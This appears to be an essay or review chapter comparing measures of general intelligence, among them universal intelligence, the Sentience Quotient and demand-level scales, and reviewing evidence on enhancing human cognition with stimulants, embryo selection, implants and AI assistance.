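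Chen and colleagues then consider three tiers of evidence, as Erika Johnson of UC San Diego explains. The first is adequate conversation of the kind Turing's game tests, the second is expert work such as olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the third is revolutionary discovery. The best language models have reached the first two tiers. In one study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Few people ever reach the third tier. Chen and colleagues argue that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, so it would be unfair to ask more of a machine.

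The comment requires enough breadth and depth, not a general factor, so it is closer to the DeepMind levels than to a score. A general factor would not settle the matter anyway, since weak models can have one too. But "human-level" still needs a reference group and a list of tasks, and the dispute is largely about which tasks belong on it.

Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, noticed an inconsistency in how Chen and colleagues treat general intelligence. They define it by what humans can do, but when critics object that language models have no body, they reply that requiring one is a bias towards humans. Their example is Stephen Hawking, whose paralysis did not reduce his intelligence. The critics' objection holds only if controlling a hand is a cognitive task, in which case the models fail at an important one. Morris and colleagues avoid the inconsistency by excluding physical tasks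 from the start.

Learning raises the same problem. Some object that models need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. That is true of chess playing, but if learning is also one of the abilities being assessed, as it is in DeepMind's cognitive framework, the slower learner does worse on learning.

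Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that AGI originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar situations, and that success on benchmarks does not establish it. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly objects that existing benchmarks leave out some of what general intelligence needs. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people and models judged how reliable news sources were. The models often reached the same verdicts as people, but they stayed confident when there was little evidence and people held back. This is good evidence of a measurable difference that a count of right answers would miss. The reply's economic evidence is weaker because it includes a 2023 analysis of which job tasks AI could do, while the claim at issue concerns 2026 systems.

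Other critics object to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also at Daily Nous, points out that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. This shows that right answers do not guarantee intelligence, but Maudlin only assumes that language models resemble the table when he offers them as real examples of unintelligent systems that give good answers. His better point is that our evidence about other people includes knowing how they came to give their answers. For ranking, such knowledge matters most when it helps to predict how a system will do on untested tasks.

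Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that the known mechanism by which language models generate text already explains their behaviour, so there is no need to infer understanding. Before inferring it, he would require evidence that this mechanism could not fully explain. This standard seems too strict, since a complete theory of the brain would then count against human intelligence. The mechanism is also known only in outline. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, says researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

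On Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view, an absurd mistake does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, because a very capable but unfamiliar mind would probably make some. The link between winning an olympiad medal and being able to run a household budget comes from experience with people, so a system's medal does not show that it can run one. On their account, a model could have general intelligence without being at human level, or at any other single level.

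The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) also criticizes the question more than the answer, and objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the terms meant the same thing. Chen and colleagues also set aside the view that nobody, not even humans, has general intelligence, because they consider it too far from most discussion of AI. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts that Turing would have agreed with them. Easwaran thinks the best case for a universal kind of intelligence is a 2007 paper by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who tried to define it without using human performance as the standard.

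## Measures of intelligence that do not depend on human performance

A measure of intelligence that does not use people as its unit needs another standard. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) bases its standard on the theory of computation. Other researchers have used the physics of information processing, or what a task requires of whoever attempts it.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and propose a particular weighting of those environments. Chilson and Schwitzgebel start from nearly the same idea but conclude that any weighting would be arbitrary.

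An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pushing buttons. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good player notices and changes the guess.

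The formula adds up an agent's results in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
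- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment ten bits longer counts for 1,024 times less.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. The number puzzle is weak support for the razor, since the people who set it decided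 in advance that the simple answer was right.

The measure also weights simple environments very heavily. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the few at or below that level determine nearly the whole score.

Some of the resulting rankings are sensible. Legg and Hutter say that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A basic program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher, since it can learn a little in almost any environment.

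Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to estimate the measure and noted that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

### The same agents on two reference machines

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter therefore define K for a chosen theoretical computer, the reference machine, which must be universal (able to run any program). Choosing a different reference machine can reverse a ranking.

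An imaginary case has only three environments and compares two agents. One is a simple learner, and the other plays noughts and crosses well but otherwise acts at random.

| Environment | Learner's reward | Game player's reward | Bits on machine 1 | Bits on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling the left-hand lever pays | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Switching levers pays | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Winning at noughts and crosses pays | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3 | 1 |

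On machine 1, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8:

Learner = 0.9/2 + 0.4/4 + 0.1/8 ≈ 0.56
Game player = 0.5/2 + 0.5/4 + 0.9/8 ≈ 0.49

Machine 2 has a built-in command for noughts and crosses, much as some programming languages have one for sorting a list. The weights are now 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2:

Learner = 0.9/8 + 0.4/4 + 0.1/2 ≈ 0.26
Game player = 0.5/8 + 0.5/4 + 0.9/2 ≈ 0.64

The agents behave exactly as before, but the game player is now the more intelligent of the two.

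Legg and Hutter knew that K depends on the machine, but considered the effect small. One universal machine can imitate another if it is first given a translating program, so changing machines adds at most the length of that program to K. A few extra bits hardly matter when K measures the complexity of a very long string, but they matter much more in the formula for intelligence, where K is an exponent. The two-bit change in the example makes a weight four times larger or smaller, and a 20-bit change would alter it by a factor of about a million.

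*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the choice of reference machine can greatly change an agent's score. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the test. If it uses a different one, its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. For any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine for the test that gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

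In one of their constructions, an environment gives the agent either full reward forever or none at all, depending on its first action. Suppose the reference machine assigns this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. An agent whose first action happens to be the right one then scores above 0.999, and any other agent scores below 0.001, regardless of how they perform in other environments.

Nobody would choose that machine in practice. Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but they know of no accepted test for a natural one. They describe an attempt to identify natural machines by comparing how short a program each universal machine needs to imitate the others, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Someone could instead require short translations to and from a standard machine, but would then have to choose the standard.

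Dropping the weights and asking only whether one agent dominates another doesn't help. In the earlier example of three minds and three tasks, mind C came last under any weighting. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent comes last under every weighting when the comparison covers every environment a computer could simulate, because for any agent, some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes anything else.

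The formula therefore contains no human scores, but it gives no ranking until a person chooses the machine. If the person picks one on which familiar problems have short programs, human ideas of what is simple will influence every score.

### The same test for people and a program

Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, complained that every psychological test in use either lacked a mathematical basis or could not be given to every kind of subject, including animals, machines, groups and hybrids. Two members of that project, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, had already proposed a remedy in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010). Their test replaces the infinite sum with a limited sample of environments and uses computable estimates of complexity. It also takes time into account and adapts its difficulty to the subject. They called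 it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop at any time and still have an estimate.

They also argued for two restrictions on the environments. Acting at random should earn an average of zero, and no series of actions should trap the agent in permanent reward or punishment. The second restriction rules out the all-or-nothing environment that Leike and Hutter later used. Testers still have to choose how to measure complexity, however.

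In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues built a simplified version and gave it to 20 people from a university department, aged 20 to 50. The researchers gave the same 20 tests to Q-learning, a standard program that learns from rewards which action works best in each situation.

The player moves between cells, some of which are connected. Two other characters, Good and Evil, each move in a fixed, repeating pattern and leave positive or negative rewards. The player sees the whole board but isn't told which character is which. The test showed people neutral symbols for the characters, because a skull would have revealed which one was Evil. Each test had seven boards, with three to nine cells and 20 to 80 moves per board, and took roughly 20 minutes.

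| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per move, from −1 to 1 | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.26 | −0.44 |

The people and the program both did better than chance, which would give a score of zero, and both did worse when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns. The difference between their average scores was not statistically significant, but with only 20 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Its published statistics are consistent with a true advantage of up to about 0.05 for people or 0.09 for the program.

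The comparison was also biased in both directions. The researchers chose Q-learning's settings by trying 400 combinations on 1,000 practice sessions each, whereas people started without practice. But people could apply what they learned on one board to the next.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues said the test was probably not general enough, rather than concluding that Q-learning is as intelligent as a university researcher. They said they don't consider Q-learning very intelligent. They argued that favouring simple environments leaves little room for building on earlier knowledge or dealing with others, which people are good at. Good and Evil, for example, never reacted to the player. They also noted that simple programs can do well on ordinary IQ tests, so a test that works among people and among machines may still fail to put both on one scale.

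This reading seems right, because the 20 people could also hold a conversation or learn to drive, and Q-learning could do neither without much more engineering. But the researchers judged the test by whether it ranked people well above a simple program. If a test loses credibility whenever it ranks people too low, people are still part of the standard, even though no human score appears in it. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since the makers of early thermometers presumably checked that boiling water gave a higher reading than ice, and only later trusted the instrument over their own skin. However, universal intelligence has not yet earned that kind of trust.

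### Freitas's Sentience Quotient

Freitas (1984), in *Xenopsychology*, wanted a scale that could include extraterrestrials. His Sentience Quotient, or SQ, is

SQ = log₁₀(I / M),

where I is the number of bits of information a brain processes each second and M is its mass in kilograms. Each step up the scale multiplies the processing rate per kilogram by ten. Freitas estimated that a human nerve cell weighs about 10^−10 kg and processes at least 1,000 bits a second. That makes 10^13 bits per second per kilogram, or an SQ of +13.

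| Brain or computer | SQ |
|---|---|
| The most efficient brain that physics allows | +50 |
| A computer made from superconducting switches | +23 |
| A person | +13 |
| Cray I, a supercomputer | About +9 |
| Apple II, a home computer | +5 |
| A Venus flytrap counting touches before it closes | About +1 |
| Most plants | Around −2 |
| The least efficient brain imaginable | −70 |

The limits of the scale come from physics. For the bottom, Freitas imagined a single nerve cell with the mass of the universe, 10^52 kg, that takes the age of the universe, about 10^18 seconds, to process one bit. The top is based on the scientist Hans Bremermann's argument that quantum mechanics limits any kilogram of matter to processing about 10^50 bits a second.

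The human value is less certain than the table suggests. Freitas's earlier book *Xenology* says that a 70 kg man can process at least 10^12 bits a second, which gives an SQ of only about +10. This value differs from the table's because it uses a different estimate of the processing rate and includes the whole body in the mass. If body weight counts, a man who doubles his weight loses 0.3 points even though his intelligence has not changed.

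The bigger problem is that the SQ doesn't measure ability. Deleting Stockfish from a laptop leaves its SQ unchanged, but the laptop can no longer play chess. A newborn baby and a professor of physics get about the same rating because their nerve cells are much the same. Freitas says honeybees and people are also within several points of each other. Because the SQ is divided by mass, a thousand people working together have the same SQ as one of them, although they can do far more.

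Freitas acknowledged most of this. He described the SQ as a limit on potential, and said a brain with a high SQ could still be very stupid if it was small or badly programmed. Even as a limit, the SQ describes only efficiency, since a large brain can make up for a low rate per kilogram. The SQ has the best claim of any of these measures to be independent of people, because its unit and limits come from physics and it leaves out everything a mind does with the information.

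### Rating tasks by what they require

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates tasks on 18 scales of demand, then uses the rated tasks to measure AI systems. Hernández-Orallo, who helped design the 2010 test, is a co-author. Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. Length matters because ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder to get right than one sum, even though none requires better arithmetic.

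Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+", with a description and three examples at each level. The language model GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with levels that five people agreed on.

The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, as long as the question requires no higher level on any other scale. A model with an ability of 2 in logic and 4 in chemistry will probably fail a question that requires level 4 in logic, however easy the chemistry is.

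This separates ability from the difficulty of the test. Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B answered 62 per cent of one set of science questions correctly, and its ability in natural science was 4.3. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating the hardest questions 500 times would bring its score below 40 per cent but leave its ability at 4.3. Unlike a model's score on the general factor, its ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

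#### How people set the levels

The levels themselves are based on human performance. Zhou and colleagues based the knowledge levels roughly on stages of education. After looking at statistics on how many people reach each stage, they adopted a rule that about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, and then extended it to every scale.

| Level | Education, for knowledge questions | People who can answer |
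|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elementary school | Everyone |
| 2 | Middle school | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | High school | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | Undergraduate | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | Graduate | 1 in 10,000 |

Under a more exact version of the rule, a random sample of 10^l people should have at least a 95 per cent chance of including someone who answers the question correctly. The paper defines a question's level as the highest l for which this is true, but "highest" must be a mistake for "lowest", because a larger sample is more likely to include someone who knows the answer.

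The study did not give the questions to a sample of the population, so these proportions are not measurements, and some look wrong. For example, the paper suggests that a puzzle about false beliefs might be at level 4 for understanding other minds. In the puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and a child has to say where Sally will look. The rule implies that only one person in 1,000 could answer a level 4 question, but most five-year-olds can answer this one.

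Zhou and colleagues also want a ratio scale, on which level 6 demands twice as much as level 3, but the rule doesn't support this. Under the rule, one person in 100 can do level 3 tasks and one in 100,000 can do level 6 tasks, which is a thousandfold difference. And if tasks that everyone can do were numbered 0 instead of 1, the same two levels would be 2 and 5, so the ratio would no longer be two to one.

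#### How well the levels predict success

The ratings help predict which questions a model will get right. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to estimate the chance of success from a question's ratings on the 18 demands and a rating of how hard its answer is to guess. They then paired questions the model had answered correctly with questions it had not, and checked how often the program gave the higher chance to the one the model had answered correctly. Random guessing would do this 50 per cent of the time.

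| Questions to predict | From the demand ratings | From a language model trained on the question text |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training questions | 84% | 84% |
| From tasks not used in training | 81% | 79% |
| From benchmarks not used in training | 75% | Much lower than on new tasks |

The program for each model took 4 seconds to train, compared with 300 hours for the language model. Its advantage on unfamiliar material is useful because people most need predictions there. But at 75 per cent accuracy, the program still puts one pair in four in the wrong order.

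GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, at 88 per cent. It also supplied the ratings, so they may partly reflect what is hard for GPT-4o. This is probably not the main reason it was so predictable, because Llama 3.1 405B was close behind at 87 per cent. *Scales++* (2025), which aims to make testing cheaper by using fewer questions, also relies on GPT-4o to rate the demands.

Predicting a model's results successfully doesn't show that the levels are right for people, because any consistent rating of difficulty would help with that, even if the proportions in the table were wrong by a factor of a hundred. To test whether the scales can rank people and machines together, researchers would have to give both the same questions and check whether a person and a model with the same ability succeed about equally often on new ones.

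The scales also extend above level 5, but few of the questions are that hard. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, answered 84 per cent of them correctly. Some models had abilities above 5, which the researchers could estimate only by extending a curve past the data. Stronger models need harder questions, but the rule for setting levels becomes difficult to apply as questions get harder. At level 11 it would require one person in ten billion, and fewer than ten billion people are alive.

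Demand levels therefore depend on people when the scales are written, but not each time they are used. If every adult learned chemistry to undergraduate standard, a model at level 4 in the subject would stay at level 4, whereas its percentile would fall. However, it would no longer be true that only one person in 1,000 can do what level 4 describes.

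## How much human enhancement changes ability

An estimate that one person in 1,000 can do a certain task holds only while people's abilities stay the same. Drugs, embryo selection, brain implants and AI assistants might change those abilities, so the size of their effects matters.

*Pills or Push-Ups?* (2015) defines cognitive enhancement as an attempt to improve mental functioning beyond what good health requires. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) is therefore a treatment for a child with ADHD and an enhancement for a healthy student who takes it before an exam.

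Researchers usually report the effect of an enhancement in standard deviations:

effect = (average with the enhancement − average without it) / standard deviation

If scores follow a bell curve, an enhancement effect of 1 standard deviation moves a person from the 50th percentile of unenhanced people to the 84th. The best of eight billion people would be much further out, at about 6.3 standard deviations above the average, or an IQ of about 195. Real scores may not follow the curve that far, so this figure is only a rough guide.

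### Drugs

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies of three prescription stimulants. The participants were well rested, mostly in their twenties, and took a single dose of a drug or a placebo.

| Drug | Ability | Effect | A median person moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | All abilities tested | 0.12 | 55th percentile |
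| Modafinil | Updating what is held in memory | 0.28 | 61st |
| Methylphenidate | All abilities tested | 0.21 | 58th |
| Methylphenidate | Recall | 0.43 | 67th |
| Methylphenidate | Sustained attention | 0.42 | 66th |
| Methylphenidate | Resisting impulses | 0.27 | 61st |

These percentiles compare a person on the drug with people who have not taken it. The shifts could be smaller among adults in general, who probably differ more from one another than young volunteers do. If the spread among the volunteers were two thirds of that among all adults, the effect on recall would shrink from 0.43 to 0.29, and the drug would move the median adult only to the 61st percentile.

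Roberts and colleagues estimate the overall effect of the third drug, dextroamphetamine, at 0.21, the same as for methylphenidate. But the studies of dextroamphetamine disagreed more, so its true effect could be anywhere from slightly harmful to about 0.47. They conclude that the drug produces no improvement, but this uncertainty is not much of a reason to rule it out.

The average effects may be too high. More than 20 papers were left out of the calculation because they lacked the necessary figures, and Roberts and colleagues say that many of those had found no effect. Estimates have also fallen before. *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites an earlier analysis that gave methylphenidate an effect size of 1.4, enough to move a median person to the 92nd percentile.

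Caffeine may work about as well as prescription drugs such as methylphenidate. *Acute caffeine intervention and cognitive performance* combined 14 studies of people aged 20 or under and found an overall effect of 0.41, or 0.21 for accuracy alone. This makes the prescription drugs look less remarkable, but it doesn't show that caffeine is better than methylphenidate, because the participants and tests differed from those in the drug studies.

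#### Chess, packing and exams

Most of these studies used simple laboratory tests, and higher scores on such tests do not necessarily lead to better work. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* (Mihailov and Savulescu, 2018) describes a trial in which amateur chess players faced a computer after taking modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo. All three drugs raised scores by 3 to 4 percentage points. For a player who would otherwise score 50 per cent, that is a gain of 21 to 28 rating points under FIDE's formula.

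A grandmaster such as Carlsen is unlikely to gain as much. The amateurs thought for longer in the middle of the game, and Mihailov and Savulescu suggest that the drugs helped by stopping them from moving too hastily. Grandmasters already know how to use their time. Caffeine also did as well as modafinil in this trial, and chess players may drink as much coffee as they like.

*Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a problem that requires more systematic thought. Forty adults had to fill a knapsack with the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Each did this on four occasions, once on a placebo and once on each of the three stimulants. They found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change this. But they worked harder on the drugs and packed slightly less value. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds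 longer on each attempt and moved items in or out about six more times.

The drugs also changed how people ranked against each other. Bowman and colleagues measured how much value each move added on average, and people who were above average on the placebo tended to be below average on the drugs, while weaker players improved. This reversal appeared in the quality of each move but not in the number of problems solved. Some of it may be noise, since the people whom methylphenidate helped tended to be those whom dextroamphetamine did not, even though the two drugs act on the brain in similar ways.

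A newer trial, *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025), was closer to ordinary student life. In it, 75 healthy students studied four short texts and sat an exam on them the next day. One group took methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and the third took only placebos. Their average scores were 39.4, 40.9 and 37.8 out of 72, respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant.

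The paper's title claims more than these numbers support. The gap between the students who took the drug before the exam and those who took only placebos is about 0.36 standard deviations, not far below the effect on recall in the earlier studies. With about 25 students per group, the trial could easily have missed a real effect of that size. It would have needed roughly 120 per group to have a good chance of detecting one. The trial does show that the drug doesn't turn an average student into an outstanding one.

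#### Where drugs leave a person

Drugs can also prevent a loss of ability instead of producing a gain. Mihailov and Savulescu point out that researchers have tested modafinil mainly on people short of sleep, for whom success means staying near their normal level. Naps do this better than modafinil or amphetamine. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward* finds that stimulants offset the effect of poor sleep on children's school grades. A surgeon who takes modafinil at the end of a night shift may outperform her tired colleagues but do no better than she would have after eight hours in bed.

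All the measured effects leave a median person well inside the present human range. The best person at a task is an exception, because any improvement in her performance would extend the range by that amount. But Mihailov and Savulescu report that stimulants tend to help people who start low and to do nothing for those who start high, or even make them worse. The people closest to the top of the range therefore seem the least likely to exceed it by taking stimulants.

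### Choosing among embryos

During *in vitro* fertilisation (IVF), doctors create several embryos outside the body and transfer one or more to the womb. A clinic can test each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait. Parents could then choose the embryo with the highest score for intelligence.

Three things determine how much this would help: how many embryos there are, how well the score predicts IQ, and how much the embryos differ. For the best of ten embryos, the average gain in IQ points over a randomly chosen one is approximately

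1.54 × 15 × √(v/2).

The formula uses 1.54 because the highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and v is the share of the differences in IQ that the score predicts. The formula halves v because embryos from the same parents vary genetically about half as much as unrelated people do.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom expected embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years. Their simulation gave an average gain of 11.5 IQ points from selecting the best of ten embryos. It assumed that the predicted scores of one couple's embryos had a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which would require a genetic predictor that explains 50 per cent of the variance in IQ. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*,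 a cost-benefit analysis based on the science of 2016 and 2017, used a figure of 33 per cent and arrived at an upper limit of 9 points.

Later estimates are mostly lower. In 2019, Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points using the predictors then available. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* draws on their mathematics to simulate a choice among ten embryos when genes account for 14 per cent of the differences in a trait. If the trait were IQ and a score captured all of that, the formula would give a gain of about 6 points.

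Some companies predict larger gains. Herasight, which sells embryo screening, has an online calculator that predicts a gain of about 7 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos, according to a reader's comment in the magazine Aporia. The comment is weak evidence even of what the company claims, but the figure is possible if the genetic predictor explains about 18 per cent of the variance in IQ.

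| Estimate for the best of ten | Share of IQ differences predicted | Average gain | A child otherwise at the median moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% | 11.5 points | 78th percentile |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | 33% | 9 | 73rd |
| Herasight's calculator, as reported | 18% | 7 | 68th |
| The formula with the lower genetic share | 14% | 6 | 66th |

The table overstates all of the gains, because many couples have fewer than ten usable embryos and the chosen one may not lead to a birth. With five embryos instead of ten, a gain of 7 points falls to just over 5. The average gain is also a poor guide to the result in any one family. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, a child chosen for an expected gain of 7 points would still have about a 30% chance of having a lower IQ than a particular sibling born from the rejected embryos.

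#### Predictions without results

Every gain in the table is a prediction. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, says that polygenic embryo screening is still experimental and that most of the data come from models rather than clinical outcomes. To observe the gain, researchers would have to wait for the children to grow up. They would also need many families, because nobody can see how the unchosen embryos would have turned out.

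The predictors might also do worse in practice. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* lists several reasons: the scores rest on correlations, predict poorly, and work less well in some populations and environments. For example, if a score worked partly by identifying people from educated families, it would be of little use for choosing between embryos from the same family.

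Clinics already sell polygenic embryo screening. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* says that IVF patients in some countries can have their embryos screened, and USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized* mentions a company that offers selection by predicted cognitive ability. Professional societies have warned that polygenic screening isn't ready for clinical use, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review. Sales show that parents are interested, but not that any child has become more intelligent.

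Whether embryo selection produces enhanced humans is also debatable. A student who takes Ritalin may do better than she would have without it. But when parents choose one embryo over another, they have a different child rather than making the same child more able.

#### Several generations in a laboratory

The largest projected genetic gains come from repeated selection. In iterated embryo selection, scientists would choose the best embryo, turn its stem cells into eggs or sperm, use these to make new embryos, and choose again. *Iterated embryo selection* says this could in theory raise heritable traits by several standard deviations in a fraction of the time a child takes to grow up, and might even be a path to superintelligence. *New Paper* (2013), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, called it perhaps the only way, apart from copying brains onto computers, to raise human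 intelligence enough to affect the outcome of AI development.

A gain of several standard deviations would be enormous but would not necessarily take anyone beyond the human range. A gain of four would give an otherwise average child an IQ of 160, a level that about one person in 30,000 already reaches. To exceed everyone alive, the child would have to gain more than six standard deviations or have parents who were far above average.

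Nobody has done iterated embryo selection in humans. The main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. A less obvious obstacle is that researchers build genetic predictors from data on existing people. After several rounds of selection, the embryos would have combinations of variants that no person in the data has, and the predictor might fail, just as a formula for children's growth would fail to predict height at 40.

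### Brain implants and electrical stimulation

The best-known results with brain implants are in communication. In 2023, two American teams reported on people with paralysis who tried to speak while electrodes recorded their brain activity and a computer turned the signals into text. The systems produced 62 and 78 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong. People normally talk at around 150 words a minute. These implants are a huge improvement for someone who can't speak, but a healthy person who used one instead of talking would communicate at about half her usual speed and much less accurately.

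Speech implants are a treatment, and they leave patients below the ordinary range for speech. The trials recruited people who had lost an ability, so they can't show what an implant would do for a healthy person. A later device might add to people's memory or let them type faster than anyone can with their fingers, but such claims are projections at present. Faster output would not by itself make a person more intelligent.

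Healthy people can more easily try transcranial direct current stimulation, in which electrodes on the scalp pass a weak current through part of the brain. Mihailov and Savulescu cite an analysis that found a small benefit when people combined it with memory training. But *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment in which stimulating one area helped people learn numerical material and made them worse at using it automatically. Stimulating another area had the opposite effects.

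If that result is right, the stimulated person and her unstimulated self are like minds A and B, because one learns better and the other is more fluent. Whether the current has enhanced her depends on how much she values learning over fluency. A study that tested only learning would have missed the loss of fluency.

### People working with AI

AI assistance has had larger measured effects than any of the drugs. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, which would move a median person to about the 74th percentile.

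On average, the combination still did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of its two members did alone.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show how this can happen:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people alone did barely better than chance. They gained 14 percentage points from the AI's advice but would have gained 18 by always following it. With the birds, people were better than the AI, and the pair did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI and when to overrule it. The wider results fit this explanation. Compared with the better of the two alone, combining people with AI produced a gain of 0.46 where people were stronger and a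 loss of 0.54 where the AI was stronger.

These experiments used older AI systems. AI has since become stronger than people at many more tasks, so the kind of combination that produces a loss may have become more common. But about 85 per cent of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed list of answers. For open-ended tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the average gain was 0.19, though the true figure could be slightly below zero. People use language models largely for open-ended work, so the overall loss of 0.23 is probably a poor guide to how they do with current systems.

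The division of labour could matter too. In nearly all the experiments, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. These showed an average gain of 0.22, but three experiments are too few to establish that this works better.

#### With the tool and without it

A person using an AI tool can already outperform any unaided person. An amateur who copies Stockfish's moves will beat any grandmaster. Whether that makes her a superhuman chess player depends on whether the engine counts as part of her. Without the engine, she plays as she did before, or perhaps a little worse if she has stopped practising.

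When people are tested while using AI, researchers have to test them again without it to find out whether they have learned anything. Drug trials rarely raise this problem, since a pill works inside the person sitting the test. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey, published in 2025, one group practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot. They scored 48 per cent higher on the practice problems than pupils without it. When all the pupils then sat an exam with no chatbot, that group scored 17 per cent lower than pupils who had never had one.

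The result depended on the design of the software. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of complete answers. Their practice marks more than doubled, an even larger rise than with complete answers, but in the exam they did about as well as the pupils who had practised without AI. The hints prevented the harm but did not make the pupils better at mathematics without the tutor.

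## Whether one scale can rank enhanced humans and machines

Hall designed his six classes for AI. He reserved "transhuman" and "posthuman" for people modified by technology, and he found neither word useful for classifying machines. He would therefore use different terms for a woman with a brain implant and an AI, even if they did the same work.

### Words for origin and words for ability

Hall probably avoided the words "transhuman" and "posthuman" because they describe a mind's history. A transhuman is a person who is changing into something else, and a posthuman is someone who has finished changing. Neither word fits an AI, which was never a person. A mind's human origin also doesn't show how capable it is now.

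A thought experiment supports him. In it, a clinic scans an accountant's brain and runs the copy on a computer, while engineers elsewhere happen to write an identical program without scanning anyone. The two programs give the same answer to every question, so Hall's scale rightly puts them in the same class, whereas "posthuman" fits only the copy. But the example also counts against keeping the vocabularies apart. If the engineers' program has a level on Hall's scale, so does the copied accountant, and it would be odd to deny a level to a living person with the same abilities.

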